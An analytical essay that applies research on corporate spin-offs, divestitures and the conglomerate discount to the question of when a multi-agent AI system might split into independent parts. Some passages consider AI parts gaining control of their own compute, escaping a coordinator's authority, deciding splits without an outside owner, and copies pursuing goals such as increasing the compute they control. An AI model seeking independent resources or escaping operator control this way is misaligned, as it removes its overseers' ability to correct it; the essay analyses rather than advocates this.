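# Corporate spin-offs, divestitures and break-ups as models for when an AI system would split

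## What is a corporate break-up, and what would it mean for an AI system to split?

A corporate break-up divides one company into two or more independent companies. The original company is often a conglomerate, a firm that runs several lines of business under one headquarters. Its managers usually choose the division, sometimes under pressure from investors, but occasionally an antitrust authority or a bankruptcy court imposes it. Economists study break-ups because each one moves the boundary of a firm. Separate companies now use contracts and prices to coordinate work that one headquarters used to coordinate by instruction. In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate the same work, and answered that using a market also has costs. *Corporate Restructuring* (Eckbo and Thorburn, 2013), a survey of the empirical research, accordingly places the boundary of the firm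 at the point where transactions inside it start to cost more than market transactions.

Many AI systems now consist of numerous agents that share one set of goals and one pool of computing power. In principle, such a system could split into parts that no longer answer to a common authority. Whether evidence on firms can help predict when the system would gain from splitting depends on how similar the two cases are, which depends on what happens when a firm splits.

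### How companies separate

The main forms differ in who owns the separated business afterwards and who runs it.

| Form | What the parent does | Who owns the business afterwards | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divestiture (sell-off) | Sells a division to another company or a buyout fund | The buyer | The buyer |
| Spin-off | Gives the division's shares to its own shareholders, in proportion to their holdings | The same shareholders, at first | The new company's own board |
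| Equity carve-out | Sells some of the division's shares to the public | The parent and outside investors together | Usually the parent, through a majority stake |
| Full break-up | Divides all its main businesses among independent companies | Usually the same shareholders, at first | A separate board for each company |

Sell-offs are by far the most common form. US companies announced 2,919 of them in 2011, by Eckbo and Thorburn's count, while companies worldwide announced 172 spin-offs in 2012. A sale normally brings the parent cash and often a tax bill. A spin-off brings in no cash, and it creates no tax if it meets the conditions of US tax law. Those conditions are a useful guide to what separation means. The parent must hold at least 80% of the division's votes beforehand, hand over at least 80%, and keep no practical control. Tax also affects which form firms choose. *Corporate Divestitures*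 (Prezas and Simonyan, 2012) compared 322 spin-offs with 3,280 sell-offs between 1980 and 2006 and found that firms with higher marginal tax rates were more likely to spin off. AI systems have no obvious equivalent of this tax motive.

A carve-out only partly separates a division from its parent. The division gets its own board and its own listing, but one study that Eckbo and Thorburn cite found that the parent kept 69% of the shares on average. Carve-outs also tend not to last. Of 76 in another study, parents later bought back 23 and sold 17 outright, and a few more ended in a spin-off or liquidation.

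Full break-ups are rarer and get more attention. Axios reported in *Why conglomerates break themselves up* (2021) that three companies announced break-up plans within about a week in November 2021. General Electric and Toshiba each planned to split into three companies, and Johnson & Johnson planned to split into two.

The toy business of General Mills, the American food company, shows what a spin-off changes and what it leaves alone. In March 1985 the directors approved a plan to turn the toy group, which included Kenner Products and Parker Brothers, into a separate company. The group had sales of $782.7 million in fiscal 1984, about 14% of the General Mills total. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *General Mills to Return to Basics* (1985), the company had received expressions of interest in buying the toy group for more than its book value, but preferred a spin-off because tax would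 have eaten too much of the proceeds. Shareholders were to receive the new shares in proportion to their holdings, and the existing managers were to stay on. (The same plan called for selling the fashion division, which General Mills ended up spinning off too.)

The new company, Kenner Parker Toys, reported $419.2 million in assets. General Mills kept food, restaurant and retail businesses with assets of roughly $1.76 billion, based on figures in Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein (2002), *Learning about Internal Capital Markets from Corporate Spinoffs*. On the day of the split, the same people still owned the same factories and brands, but control was now divided between two companies. General Mills could no longer move money between toys and breakfast cereal or overrule a decision about a board game.

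Common ownership did not last either. By August 1987 Kenner Parker was resisting a $489 million hostile bid from New World Entertainment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kenner Parker Discloses Takeover Talks*. The toymaker Tonka acquired Kenner Parker that year and took on $555 million of debt in the process, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Two years after the spin-off, the toy business therefore had an owner with no particular interest in General Mills.

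### What counts as a split in an AI system

A consolidated AI system is any number of AI processes or agents that act under one set of goals, with one authority over resources and decisions. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), says it may be useful to think of many cooperating agents as a single AGI. An independent part is a component with its own resources and the final say over its own decisions, so the former whole can no longer overrule it. Fragmentation occurs when a consolidated system divides into independent parts.

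By this standard, much of what engineers call splitting is reorganisation inside the firm. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) describes a method for dividing an overloaded agent in a running system. A language model looks at the agent's tools and recent mix of work, then proposes two child agents, each with a share of the tools and a narrower range of tasks. A further step sorts the parent's memory, copying each item to the child that needs it, or to both, and dropping the rest. As in a spin-off, assets and records go to two successors, but the control loop above them checks every proposal and rejects any that would give a child a tool its parent lacked. The children are specialists with no resources they could withhold from the system that made them.

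Parallel copies are a trickier case because identical models can have different goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two instances of Anthropic's model Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. It is hard to say whether they are partners or rivals. But having a different goal does not make a copy independent. The Istanbul instance holds the keys to a corporate entity for AI agents and can limit the Copenhagen instance to looking up the price of a car to the airport, leaving it little power to pursue its own goal.

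A subagent under a coordinator resembles a corporate division with a tracking stock, a class of shares in the parent company whose dividends follow that division's results. General Motors issued the first in 1984, when it bought Electronic Data Systems. The division publishes its own accounts and can pay its managers in the tracking stock, but the parent's board still controls it and, as Eckbo and Thorburn note, can move assets in and out of it at will. Similarly, a subagent can have its own budget and score while the coordinator still controls it. If the coordinator tries to take back a component's compute and succeeds, the component is not independent and the system has not split, even if a diagram shows the component as separate.

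### Where firm and AI system correspond

The comparison between a firm and an AI system rests on four pairings.

- **Divisions and parts.** Both do specialised work inside a larger whole.
- **Headquarters and the coordinating process.** Both assign tasks, set budgets and settle disputes.
- **Capital and compute.** Both are scarce, and most uses compete for them. (For an AI system, compute here stands in for other resources too, such as data and access to tools.)
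- **Shareholders and goals.** Both supply the standard by which a decision counts as good or bad.

Comparing a company's divisions to the parts of an AI system is the least controversial pairing, and people who write about AI agents already use it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) compares the move from one agent to many with the move from a sole proprietorship to a corporate hierarchy. Agents have to keep one another up to date, send the same context repeatedly and fit their messages to rigid formats. The paper treats these burdens as internal transaction costs, the same kind of costs that limit the size of firms.

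The analogy between capital and compute is less exact. In an internal capital market, a company's headquarters divides money among its divisions. Spin-offs appealed to Gertner and colleagues as a subject because they could observe the same business first in an internal capital market and then in an external one, where it has to persuade outside investors. An AI part that became independent would need some equivalent, whether earnings to buy compute, a provider willing to sell it, or a large enough endowment at the start. Without any of these, it would be nominally independent but would soon stop running.

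AI parts also differ from corporate divisions in how easily their abilities can be kept. *What fully automated firms will look like* stresses that AIs, unlike human staff, can be copied, distilled (meaning that one model learns to reproduce another's abilities) and merged. When General Mills gave up Kenner, it gave up Kenner's designers, but an AI system could let a part go and keep a copy of everything that part knew how to do. The system ought therefore to lose less skill and knowledge in a split, though it would still have to divide its hardware, because the two sides cannot use the same chip at once.

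The analogy is weakest where it pairs shareholders with an AI system's goals. Shareholders stand outside the firm. They can compare the whole with its parts, sell one part and keep another, or replace managers who refuse a break-up that ought to happen. Much of the research on break-ups is about this gap between owners and managers. According to some of the work that Eckbo and Thorburn survey, managers are reluctant to sell assets because they value control, so break-ups often result from outside pressure. An AI system's goals, by contrast, are part of the system. They exist in its training and instructions, and the process that applies them is also the one that would be giving up authority, so no separate owner is there to notice if it judges badly.

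How much this matters depends on who controls the AI system. If a company or a person runs it and can reorganise it at will, that operator is a fair counterpart to the shareholder, and the analogy holds fairly well. If the system decides for itself, findings about how owners discipline managers apply poorly. Findings about how information and resources move between divisions may still apply, because they depend less on having an owner.

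### When a split pays

A simple test follows from the corporate literature. Eckbo and Thorburn write that a break-up creates value when keeping the assets together costs more than it brings in. Let $V_W$ be the value of the whole, $V_A$ and $V_B$ the values of two parts on their own, and $C$ the costs of separation. A split pays when

$$V_A + V_B - C > V_W,$$

with every term judged by whoever decides. Separation costs include the one-off work of dividing what the parts shared and the lasting burden of running functions twice and coordinating at a distance. (Lost coordination should count once, either in $C$ or as a lower value for the parts.) Suppose that the whole is worth 100 and the parts 70 and 40. With separation costs of 8 the split yields 102 and is worth doing. With costs of 12 it yields 98 and is not.

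Investors do a version of this sum when they compare a conglomerate's market value with what its businesses might fetch separately. Any shortfall is called the conglomerate discount. AI systems have no share price, so someone has to estimate all four terms. The value of the whole is easy to underestimate. It should be the value of the best arrangement that keeps the system in one piece, since a unified system may be able to get many of the gains of separation by reorganising itself. It should also include whatever the parts gain from one another. According to Axios, defenders of General Electric used to argue that a better way of spinning a machine could help its turbines, jet engines and medical scanners alike. This argument is probably stronger for AI systems, because an improvement to one agent can be copied to all the others.

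The test looks different for a spin-off and a sale. A spin-off resembles a split into parts that share goals. Whoever decides can count the full value of both, just as General Mills shareholders could count their Kenner Parker shares. A sale resembles handing a part to someone with other goals. The value of that part to its former whole then drops out of the sum, and what the whole receives for it, $P$, takes its place:

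$$V_A + P - C > V_W.$$

For a company, $P$ is mostly the sale price, which can be high because a buyer may run the division better than the seller did. A food company that sells its shirt brand loses little if the new owner makes bad shirts. But for an AI system whose goals concern the world at large, $P$ must also include the effects of what the part does afterwards, including the chance that it works against those goals. Other things equal, this makes the equivalent of a sale less attractive to such a system than to a firm.

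Parts that have the same goals when they split might not keep them, just as Kenner Parker's shareholders changed within two years. With AI, the parts could conflict as soon as they divide, because copying a goal does not always produce a shared goal. Two copies with the goal "make this patient well" would work toward the same outcome, but two copies with the goal "increase the compute that I control" would compete with each other.

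### What others have said about firms and AI

No published work appears to have used the evidence on corporate break-ups to work out when an AI system would split. The spin-off and divestiture studies are about companies, so applying them to AI systems is inference, as are the pairings above and the way the test treats goals. The inference is safest where a mechanism depends on something agents and corporate divisions share, such as the effort of passing information along, and least safe where it depends on taxes or a stock market.

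Several works address related questions. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies Coase's question to the inside of a single AI system, asking why its designer should not make every parameter a separate module competing in a huge internal market. Like Coase, it answers that competition has overheads, and with too many modules these outweigh the value of what the competition reveals. This argument is about how finely to divide a system that stays whole. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers how AI agents would change the size of ordinary firms. It sees a tendency towards concentration if the agents bring falling marginal costs, which they might do partly because a firm can copy better data and algorithms across all its agents.

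Wei Dai had gone further in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), suggesting that copies of one AGI, all aligned to the same person, could coordinate at much lower cost and so profitably take over much larger pieces of the economy than any company owns today. If he is right, the benefits of staying together grow as the AI gets better, and $V_W$ becomes harder to exceed.

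## Are diversified firms worth less than their parts?

Whether splitting a firm would raise its value depends on what the parts would be worth on their own. Nobody can observe that while the firm is whole, so economists estimate it from companies that already stand alone. The first large-scale estimates, in the early 1990s, suggested that diversified American firms were worth about a seventh less than their parts. Researchers have reproduced this gap many times since, but they still disagree about whether it means that the firms would gain by splitting, that they were weaker businesses to begin with, or only that the comparison is flawed.

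### How the measure works

The standard method prices each division as if it were a typical specialist in its industry. Researchers take the division's sales and multiply them by the ratio of market value to sales at the median specialist. Adding up the divisions gives the firm's imputed value, which they compare with its actual value (the market value of its shares plus the book value of its debt):

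$$V_{\text{imputed}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i \, m_i, \qquad EV = \ln\left(\frac{V_{\text{actual}}}{V_{\text{imputed}}}\right),$$

where $S_i$ is the sales of division $i$ and $m_i$ is the specialist's ratio, or multiple. $EV$ is the firm's excess value. If it is below zero the firm trades at a discount, and if it is above zero the firm trades at a premium.

Suppose that a company has three divisions with sales of 100, 60 and 40, and that specialists in their industries are worth 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0 times their sales. The imputed value is 150 + 60 + 80 = 290. If investors value the whole company at 250, its excess value is ln(250/290), or −0.148, which a researcher would report as a discount of about 15%. (In ordinary percentages the shortfall is 13.8%.)

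This measure comes from *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (Berger and Ofek, 1995), which used 15,287 observations of US firms from 1986 to 1991 and found an average loss in value of 13% to 15%. Overinvestment and subsidies between divisions contributed to the loss, which was smaller when a firm's divisions were in the same broad industry. Across the sample, a 15% discount amounted to about $250 billion.

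Lang and Stulz (1993), in *Tobin's Q, Corporate Diversification and Firm Performance*, had reached a similar result using Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Between 1978 and 1990, the q of diversified firms was 0.27 to 0.54 lower than that of specialized firms, which averaged about 1.5. The gap existed even among firms that had not changed their number of divisions for years. Lang and Stulz thought that firms diversify in search of growth once they have run out of opportunities in their own business. If so, some of the gap predated diversification.

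Outside universities, the discount came to be seen as settled fact. Eulerich and Fligge (2025), in *Reevaluating the conglomerate discount in Germany*, note that management textbooks, consultancies and activist investors all use it, citing Boston Consulting Group and the activist fund Bluebell Capital Partners as examples. Such sources deserve some caution, because consultancies sell advice on restructuring and activist funds hope to profit when a company gives in and restructures.

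### A discount compared with what?

Belén Villalonga, an economist then at Harvard Business School, argued that much of the disagreement came from people meaning different things by the word. Villalonga, in *Research Roundtable Discussion* (2003), separates three claims:

- A diversified firm is worth less than specialist firms in the same industries.
- It is worth less than its divisions would be worth if it split now.
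- It is worth less than it would have been had it never diversified.

A decision to split should depend on whether splitting would add value now, not on whether the firm should have diversified in the first place. A company may have overpaid badly for an insurer ten years ago and still run it better today than anyone else would. Conversely, a merger may have made sense when outside finance was hard to get, but stopped making sense once capital markets improved.

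The standard measure only compares a diversified company with specialists. In the example above, the company is worth 40 less than its imputed value, but a split would recover that 40 only if each independent division were worth as much as the median specialist in its industry. Suppose the divisions are rather weak businesses that would be worth 1.3, 0.85 and 1.75 times their sales on their own, or 251 together. The measured discount would still be 15%, but a split would gain only 1, which is less than almost any real separation costs.

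Stock market reactions don't settle whether diversified firms are worth less than their parts. Share prices tend to rise when firms announce spin-offs and sales, but most studies find that they also rise when firms announce diversifying acquisitions. Taken at face value, this evidence would show both that diversified firms should split and that specialists should diversify. Villalonga interprets it as a sign that investors welcome any change of strategy at a firm that is doing worse than its competitors.

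### Were the firms already worth less?

Firms do not diversify at random, so comparing diversified firms with undiversified ones may pick up differences that existed before diversification, which is known as the selection problem. Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, found that firms that diversified were already trading at a discount beforehand. Their raw estimates showed a discount of 9% to 13%. After they corrected for selection, the estimates ranged from no discount to a 30% premium.

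Researchers correct for selection in several ways. Some compare each firm that diversified with one that looked equally likely to diversify but didn't. Others find something that pushes firms to diversify without otherwise affecting their value, and use only the diversification that results from it. Each method depends on assumptions that are hard to check, and a range of 30 percentage points suggests that the choice of method matters a great deal. The corrections therefore give good reason to doubt the discount, but they are weak evidence for a large premium.

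Graham, Lemmon and Wolf, in *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* (2002), found that many of the businesses diversifying firms bought were already valued below the norm for their industry. The standard measure values each acquired business at its industry's normal multiple, so buying one of these businesses creates an apparent discount even though no value has been lost. Accounting for this reduced their estimates of the discount from 9.6–13.7% to 5.7–6.6%. A firm that spins off such a business should not expect the market to price it like a typical specialist, since the market did not do so before the acquisition.

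Selection probably doesn't explain all of the discount, though. In *Does Diversification Destroy Value?*, Lamont and Polk (2002) studied changes that firms had not chosen. When investment in one of a firm's industries grows and investment in another shrinks, the firm's divisions become less alike without any decision by its managers. They found that firms lost value when this happened, which is hard to explain by weak firms choosing to diversify. Villalonga objects that this measure of how much a firm's divisions differ has almost no correlation with how diversified the firm is. The result may therefore be evidence of the cost of keeping businesses with very different needs under one headquarters, rather than the cost of having several businesses.

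Poor governance could also produce a discount, if poorly governed firms are both worth less and more likely to diversify. Hoechle, Schmid and colleagues (2011), in *Poor Corporate Governance and the Diversification Discount*, added a large set of governance measures to the usual comparison, and the discount narrowed by 16% to 21%. In a model that treats both diversification and governance as choices the firm makes, it narrowed by about 37%. In another type of selection model, the governance measures removed the discount. Hoechle and colleagues give more weight to the 37% estimate.

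Their finding partly answers the work on selection, because both of their selection models still showed a significant discount before they added governance. But an earlier study, *Corporate governance and firm diversification* (2000), found no compelling evidence that governance explains the loss of value, so governance looks like a partial explanation at best. It also complicates the case for a break-up, because a firm with a weak board might gain as much from a better board as from a split.

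### Are the data and the comparison firms any good?

Most of these studies relied on Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, for data on divisions. Companies choose how to group their activities into reported segments, and during the years studied they had to report only segments that made up at least 10% of sales, assets or profits. About a quarter of the changes in firms' number of segments came from changes in reporting alone, while the business stayed the same.

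Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, tested how much this mattered using census records of individual US workplaces. Her sample covered 12,708 firm-years (one firm observed in one year) from 1989 to 1996. The average firm reported 1.7 segments but had 7.9 lines of business in the census records, and the most diversified had 133. The share of firms counted as diversified rose from 36% using company reports to 79% using census records.

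Villalonga got opposite answers from two sources of data on the same firms. Relative to their industries, diversified firms had a Tobin's q (market value divided by the replacement cost of assets) 0.18 lower than specialists when she used the segments they reported, but 0.28 higher when she used census records.

She offers two explanations. Census records pick up many closely related activities that company accounts lump together, so there may be a discount for combining unrelated businesses and a premium for combining related ones. Alternatively, diversified firms may group their activities in ways that make their divisions look weak beside specialists. Her data could not rule out either explanation. The premium was also not statistically significant among purely manufacturing firms, so her result doesn't prove that diversification raises a firm's value, though it does make the original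 discount much less certain.

A smaller problem is that the standard measure takes debt at book value, so it misses any value that diversification may add by making a company's debt safer. One study that Villalonga reviews found that correcting this error removed a discount of 4.5%. However, in *Is there Really no Conglomerate Discount?*, Ammann, Hoechle and Schmid (2011) still found a substantial discount, which shrank by only a small fraction when they valued debt at market prices.

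A more damaging criticism is that the standard method compares diversified firms with much smaller and younger specialists. Hund, Monk and Tice (2024), in *The Berger–Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, found that the diversified firms had on average about 15 times the sales of the specialists matched to them and were 3.5 times as old. Larger and older firms have lower ratios of value to sales, whether or not they are diversified. A typical firm with sales of $400 million was worth 1.60 times its sales, and one with sales of $200 million was worth 1.78 times. If a $400 million firm has two equal divisions, comparing it with two specialists half its size produces a discount of 10.7% from size alone.

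To test this, Hund and colleagues replaced each diversified firm with a specialist of about the same size and calculated the specialist's "discount" as if it too had divisions. The specialists had a discount of 10.6%, compared with 15.2% for the real diversified firms. Most of the difference came from very small firms, and it was not statistically significant for firms above the median sales of $250 million. The specialists could not have recovered their 10.6% by splitting, because they had no separate industries to split into. When Hund and colleagues matched firms by size and age rather than by industry, diversified firms showed a small premium, which became insignificant after controlling for other characteristics. The result was much the same when they also matched firms on their main industry.

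Hund and colleagues also use a far larger sample than the original study, with 102,497 observations between 1977 and 2016. The traditional method still gives a discount of about 11% in this sample, so the early results were not limited to the 1980s. However, Hund and colleagues disagree with the selection studies. When they repeated one of Villalonga's corrections for selection on their larger sample, the discount barely changed. The critics of the discount therefore agree that diversification does not destroy value on average, but they disagree about what produced the measured discount.

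*Conglomerate Industry Choice and Product Differentiation* (Hoberg and Phillips, 2011) also looked for better comparison firms. It matched each conglomerate with a weighted mix of specialists whose annual reports described their products in similar words. On average, conglomerates traded at no discount to these mixes. But those that a mix of specialists could easily reproduce did trade at a discount, and those that were hard to reproduce traded at a modest premium. This difference is more useful than any average to somebody considering a split, because it suggests which firms could lose value by splitting.

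Boguth, Duchin and Simutin value the divisions of conglomerates by comparing them with other conglomerates. When Eulerich and Fligge tried this approach on German firms, the discount became insignificant. This is weaker evidence against a discount than it seems, because a loss shared by all conglomerates would presumably lower the benchmark too.

### Is there still a discount?

Eulerich and Fligge applied most of these corrections to a single dataset of about 6,000 firm-years from listed German companies between 2000 and 2019. Ordinary comparisons gave a discount of 7.9% to 11.5%, depending on the measure of value. Estimates for single years ranged from a discount of 23.1% to a premium of 5.4%, and 37% of the conglomerates traded at a premium on average.

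Correcting for selection made the most difference. Eulerich and Fligge used factors such as how common conglomerates were in an industry and how many mergers took place there to isolate diversification that came from a firm's surroundings. Diversification had no significant effect on value in any of the 12 versions of the test. They conclude that diversified firms do trade at a discount but that diversification does not cause it. This may be a little too strong, because tests of this sort are usually imprecise and could miss a modest effect. Industries that attract conglomerates may also differ from others in ways that affect value.

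The relationship may also have changed over time. *Does the Diversification–Firm Performance Relationship Change Over Time?* (Schommer, Richter and Karna, 2019) combined 267 studies covering more than 60 years of research. These studies measured performance by profits and growth as well as by market value. For unrelated diversification, the average correlation with performance was −0.15 in the 1970s, −0.10 in the 1980s, −0.06 in the 1990s and −0.02 from 2000 onwards, the last of which is not distinguishable from zero. For related diversification, it stayed close to zero throughout. Even the largest of these correlations, −0.15, accounts for only about 2% of the differences in performance between firms.

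Schommer and colleagues suggest that pressure from shareholders and competitors forced the worst conglomerates to refocus, so that the firms still diversified are the ones that manage it well. This fits an older result from Berger and Ofek (1996). *Bustup takeovers of value-destroying diversified firms* found that firms with larger measured losses in value from diversification were more likely to be taken over, and that those with the largest losses were most likely to go to buyout groups, which often broke them up.

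If this is right, the discount may have disappeared partly because the firms with the most to gain from splitting had already split, so its decline is not evidence that splitting never paid. The evidence is indirect, though. Schommer and colleagues did not test what caused the change, had only 13 estimates for unrelated diversification since 2000, and warn that their correlations do not establish causation.

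### What carries over to an AI system

An AI system has no share price, so we can't infer anything about one from the size of the discount. The explanations for the discount might still apply if they concern how a company works rather than how investors price it.

Disagreement between investors can create a discount even at a well-run firm. Suppose one investor values a company's toy business at 60 and its food business at 40, and another values them the other way round. Each would pay 100 for the whole company. If it splits, and nobody can easily bet against the shares, the first investor pays 60 for the toy business and the second pays 60 for the food business. The parts sell for 120, although neither business has improved. An AI system has no shares for optimists to bid on, so this explanation doesn't seem to apply to it.

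The same goes for poor disclosure. Conglomerates' accounts are often hard to read, and an analyst who knows one industry may not understand the others, so investors may pay too little for a healthy firm. The operator of an AI system may also struggle to see how well each component is doing. But the system has no shares for investors to undervalue, so this is an organisational problem that does harm only if it leads to worse decisions about tasks or compute.

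One common argument against conglomerates also depends on having shareholders. Hodrick notes in *What I Teach My Students About Diversification Discount* that shareholders can spread their risk by buying shares in other companies, so they don't need a firm to do it for them. An AI system that acts on its own goals has no shareholders with other investments, so any protection it gets from combining different activities may be worth more to it than to a firm.

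Investors account for an uncertain share of the discount. Villalonga cites a study by Lamont and Polk, which found that expected cash flows explained about half of the variation in excess value between firms, and that the rest involved the returns investors expected. So even a sound estimate of the conglomerate discount would probably overstate what an AI system could gain by splitting.

Explanations based on how a firm works are more promising. Lamont and Polk's result on unlike divisions may have a counterpart if a coordinator must divide compute among parts with very different needs. The findings on relatedness, however, weaken the case for splitting many AI systems. Agents that use the same underlying model and benefit from improvements to one another resemble related businesses, for which the evidence of a discount is weakest. But an agent that writes software and one that designs proteins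 could run on the same model and still have little use for each other's data and tools, so the comparison depends on what else the agents share.

Hoberg and Phillips's finding suggests asking more directly whether separate specialists could do what the whole system does. If they could, keeping the parts together adds little, and even modest running costs might justify a split. If the system's best work comes from combining its parts in ways that specialists could not easily copy, splitting would put that work at risk. This is an inference from product descriptions and share prices, so it is a reason to investigate a particular system rather than a general rule.

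Selection would also distort comparisons between whole and divided AI systems. An operator might use one large system for difficult, interdependent work and separate agents for simple jobs, and the large system would then look worse because its work was harder, whatever the effect of its structure. But AI may allow a test that is impossible with companies. An operator could copy a system, keep one copy whole, divide the other into independent parts, and give both the same tasks and the same total compute. The parts would need real control over their own resources for the test to measure the effect of splitting. A short trial would also miss effects that take time to appear, such as the parts' goals drifting apart.

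## What happens to businesses after they separate?

Estimates of the conglomerate discount compare diversified firms with other firms. Spin-offs allow a more direct test, because researchers can follow the same businesses before and after they separate. Selection is still a problem, since the firms that choose to split are presumably those that expect to benefit, and a firm that stayed whole might have done worse if it had split.

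### How investors react to the news

Most of the evidence comes from event studies, which measure how far a company's share price moves beyond what the market as a whole would explain. Researchers first estimate how the shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return of firm $i$ on day $t$ is then

$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{M,t}),$$

where $R_{i,t}$ is the return on the firm's shares, $R_{M,t}$ is the return on a market index, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ come from the firm's past returns. Suppose that a firm with an $\alpha$ of 0 and a $\beta$ of 1.2 announces a spin-off on a day when the market rises 0.5%. Its shares should rise 0.6%. If they rise 4%, the abnormal return is 3.4%. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over the two or three days around the announcement, then average them across firms.

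*Value Creation Through Spin-Offs* (Veld and Veld-Merkoulova, 2008) combined 26 event studies and found an average abnormal return of 3.02%. Many of the studies divided their samples, giving 69 results, of which 67 were positive. Individual firms can gain far more. Canadian Pacific's shares rose almost 11% in a day in February 2001, when the company announced it would spin off four businesses, including its railway, and keep its hotels.

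For a company whose shares are worth $10 billion, 3% is $300 million. This is roughly how much investors think $V_A + V_B - C$ exceeds $V_W$, minus any part of the difference they had already expected. The gain is therefore net of the separation costs they foresee. However, the 26 studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the four earliest all draw on American spin-offs from 1963 to 1980 or 1981 and so must have many cases in common.

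The gains varied with the type of spin-off. Large spin-offs earned about 2.8 percentage points more than others, as one would expect, since separating half a company should matter more than separating a tenth of it. Spin-offs that brought a tax advantage earned about one percentage point more. Spin-offs whose managers said they wanted to go "back to basics" did not earn significantly more or less.

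Spin-offs that firms later completed had announcement returns about one percentage point lower than those they later abandoned. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, and in one of four versions of the analysis it was not significant even at that level. Veld and Veld-Merkoulova suggest that investors had already expected the completed spin-offs, so the announcement contained less news. If so, announcement returns depend on surprise as well as on how good the split is. The difference is hardly evidence that completing a split destroys value, because investors can't know on the day of the announcement which plans will fall through.

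*The impact of formal and informal institutions on stock market reactions*, a much larger meta-analysis by Arte and Vähämaa from 2026, pooled 144 studies of spin-offs, sales, carve-outs and other divestments. It reports correlations rather than percentage returns, so its results can't be compared with the 3%. The average correlation between divestment and short-term returns was 0.210, or 0.189 for spin-offs alone. For long-term returns it was 0.025, which is not distinguishable from zero. About 95% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so these averages are poor predictions for any single firm.

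### Do the gains last?

If investors judge an announcement correctly, the share price adjusts at once, leaving no abnormal return to earn later. Long-run studies usually measure returns from the date the spin-off takes effect, after the price has risen. A long-run abnormal return of zero therefore means that investors were about right, on average, when they bid the shares up, not that the split achieved nothing. A later abnormal rise would suggest that they had underestimated the benefits, and a later fall that they had been too hopeful.

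*Restructuring Through Spinoffs* (Cusatis, Miles and Woolridge, 1993) compared the stock returns of companies involved in spin-offs between 1965 and 1988 with those of similar-sized firms in the same industries. In the three years after separation, the new companies returned 33.6 percentage points more than their matches. The parents were 26.7 points ahead after two years, though their lead then shrank.

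However, only firms involved in takeovers earned the superior returns. Bidders took over or merged with about 14% of the parents and 14% of the new companies within three years, a rate Cusatis and colleagues considered unusually high. They concluded that a spin-off is a cheap way to pass a business to somebody who can run it better. The takeover of Kenner Parker soon after it left General Mills fits this pattern.

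The gain in such cases comes from a change of owner rather than from independence, so an AI system whose parts kept the same goals after splitting wouldn't get that gain.

Later studies found weaker returns, except for *Firm performance and focus* (Desai and Jain, 1999), which found large gains in a sample that mostly overlapped with the earlier study's. *Spin-offs, Ex Ante* (McConnell, Ozbilgin and Wahal, 2001) applied the earlier study's method to 96 spin-offs from 1989 to 1995 to test whether an investor who had read that study could have profited from it. *Do spin-offs really create value?* (Veld and Merkoulova, 2004) found no significant gains in Europe. The table shows the three-year returns, in percentage points above those of matching firms.

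| Study | Sample | Parents | New companies | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusatis and colleagues | US, 1965–1988 | 18.1 | 33.6* | 13.9 |
| Desai and Jain | US, 1975–1991 | 15.2 | 32.3* | 19.8* |
| McConnell and colleagues | US, 1989–1995 | 5.1 | −20.9 | not reported |
| Veld and Merkoulova | Europe, 1987–2000 | −0.4 | 15.2 | 2.0 |

\* Significant at the 5% level, by the study's own calculation.

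Even the significant results are doubtful. The economist Eugene Fama objected that the 1993 study treated each firm's return as independent, even though the returns of firms that split around the same time often rise and fall together. Desai and Jain did not correct for this either.

A few extreme cases can also decide the result. In the sample that McConnell and colleagues studied, parent companies were 19.2 percentage points ahead after two years, but 9.3 points behind without Republic Industries, whose shares had risen from $3.50 to $82.43. The results also depended on the comparison group. Over three years, the new companies trailed similar-sized firms in their industries by 20.9 points but beat portfolios of firms with similar size and accounting value by 26.9. Takeovers were about as common as in the earlier period, so they don't explain the weaker returns.

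Some more recent studies still find gains for the new companies. LeCompte, in *How About Spinoffs?*, quotes a study covering 36 years in which spin-offs earned significant excess returns, while their parents' excess returns disappeared once the researchers corrected for a single outlier. *Spin-offs and Long-run Stock Price Performance in the Nordics* found a similar difference between new companies and parents in 50 cases from 2001 to 2024. But it compared the companies with national share indices, which is a looser test than matching each firm with a similar one, and 62% of its observations were Swedish.

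Consultancies publish more recent figures, which conflict. McKinsey's *Beating the odds* reports that 55% of large spin-offs between 2000 and 2022 had negative combined returns three years later. The median excess return was −1.1% overall, falling from 5.1% for spin-offs in 2000–2009 to −4.4% for those since 2010. EY's *How CFOs can turn corporate separation into a growth strategy* gives an average excess return of 12% for separations after 2020. Both firms sell advice on separations, and their figures support their arguments, McKinsey's that most companies do them badly and EY's that they are a route to growth.

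The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. EY's figure includes sales and carve-outs and covers a shorter period. It is also an average, so a few companies like Republic Industries can raise it much more than they could raise a median like McKinsey's. Even among companies that never split, a few very high returns raise the average, so more than half of any group will often trail the market. The 55% count is therefore weak evidence that spin-offs fail, though it is better evidence that they don't reliably succeed.

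### Do the businesses themselves improve?

Profits are a better guide than share prices to how well an organisation works. *Corporate focus and value creation* (Daley, Mehrotra and Sivakumar, 1997) compares spin-offs in which the parent and division were in different industries with those in which they were in the same one. Operating performance improved significantly after the cross-industry spin-offs and did not improve after the others. Share prices followed the same pattern when firms announced the spin-offs.

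Daley and colleagues found that the business the parent kept improved, but the one it spun off did not. They infer that managers did better once they could concentrate on the operations they understood. They also tested whether spin-offs help by committing managers not to prop up weak divisions, and found no strong evidence that this happens.

Desai and Jain reached similar conclusions from 155 spin-offs. When a spin-off made the company more focused, the combined shares outperformed those of matching firms by 33.4 percentage points over three years. Otherwise they lagged by 14.3 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Operating performance also improved more when focus increased.

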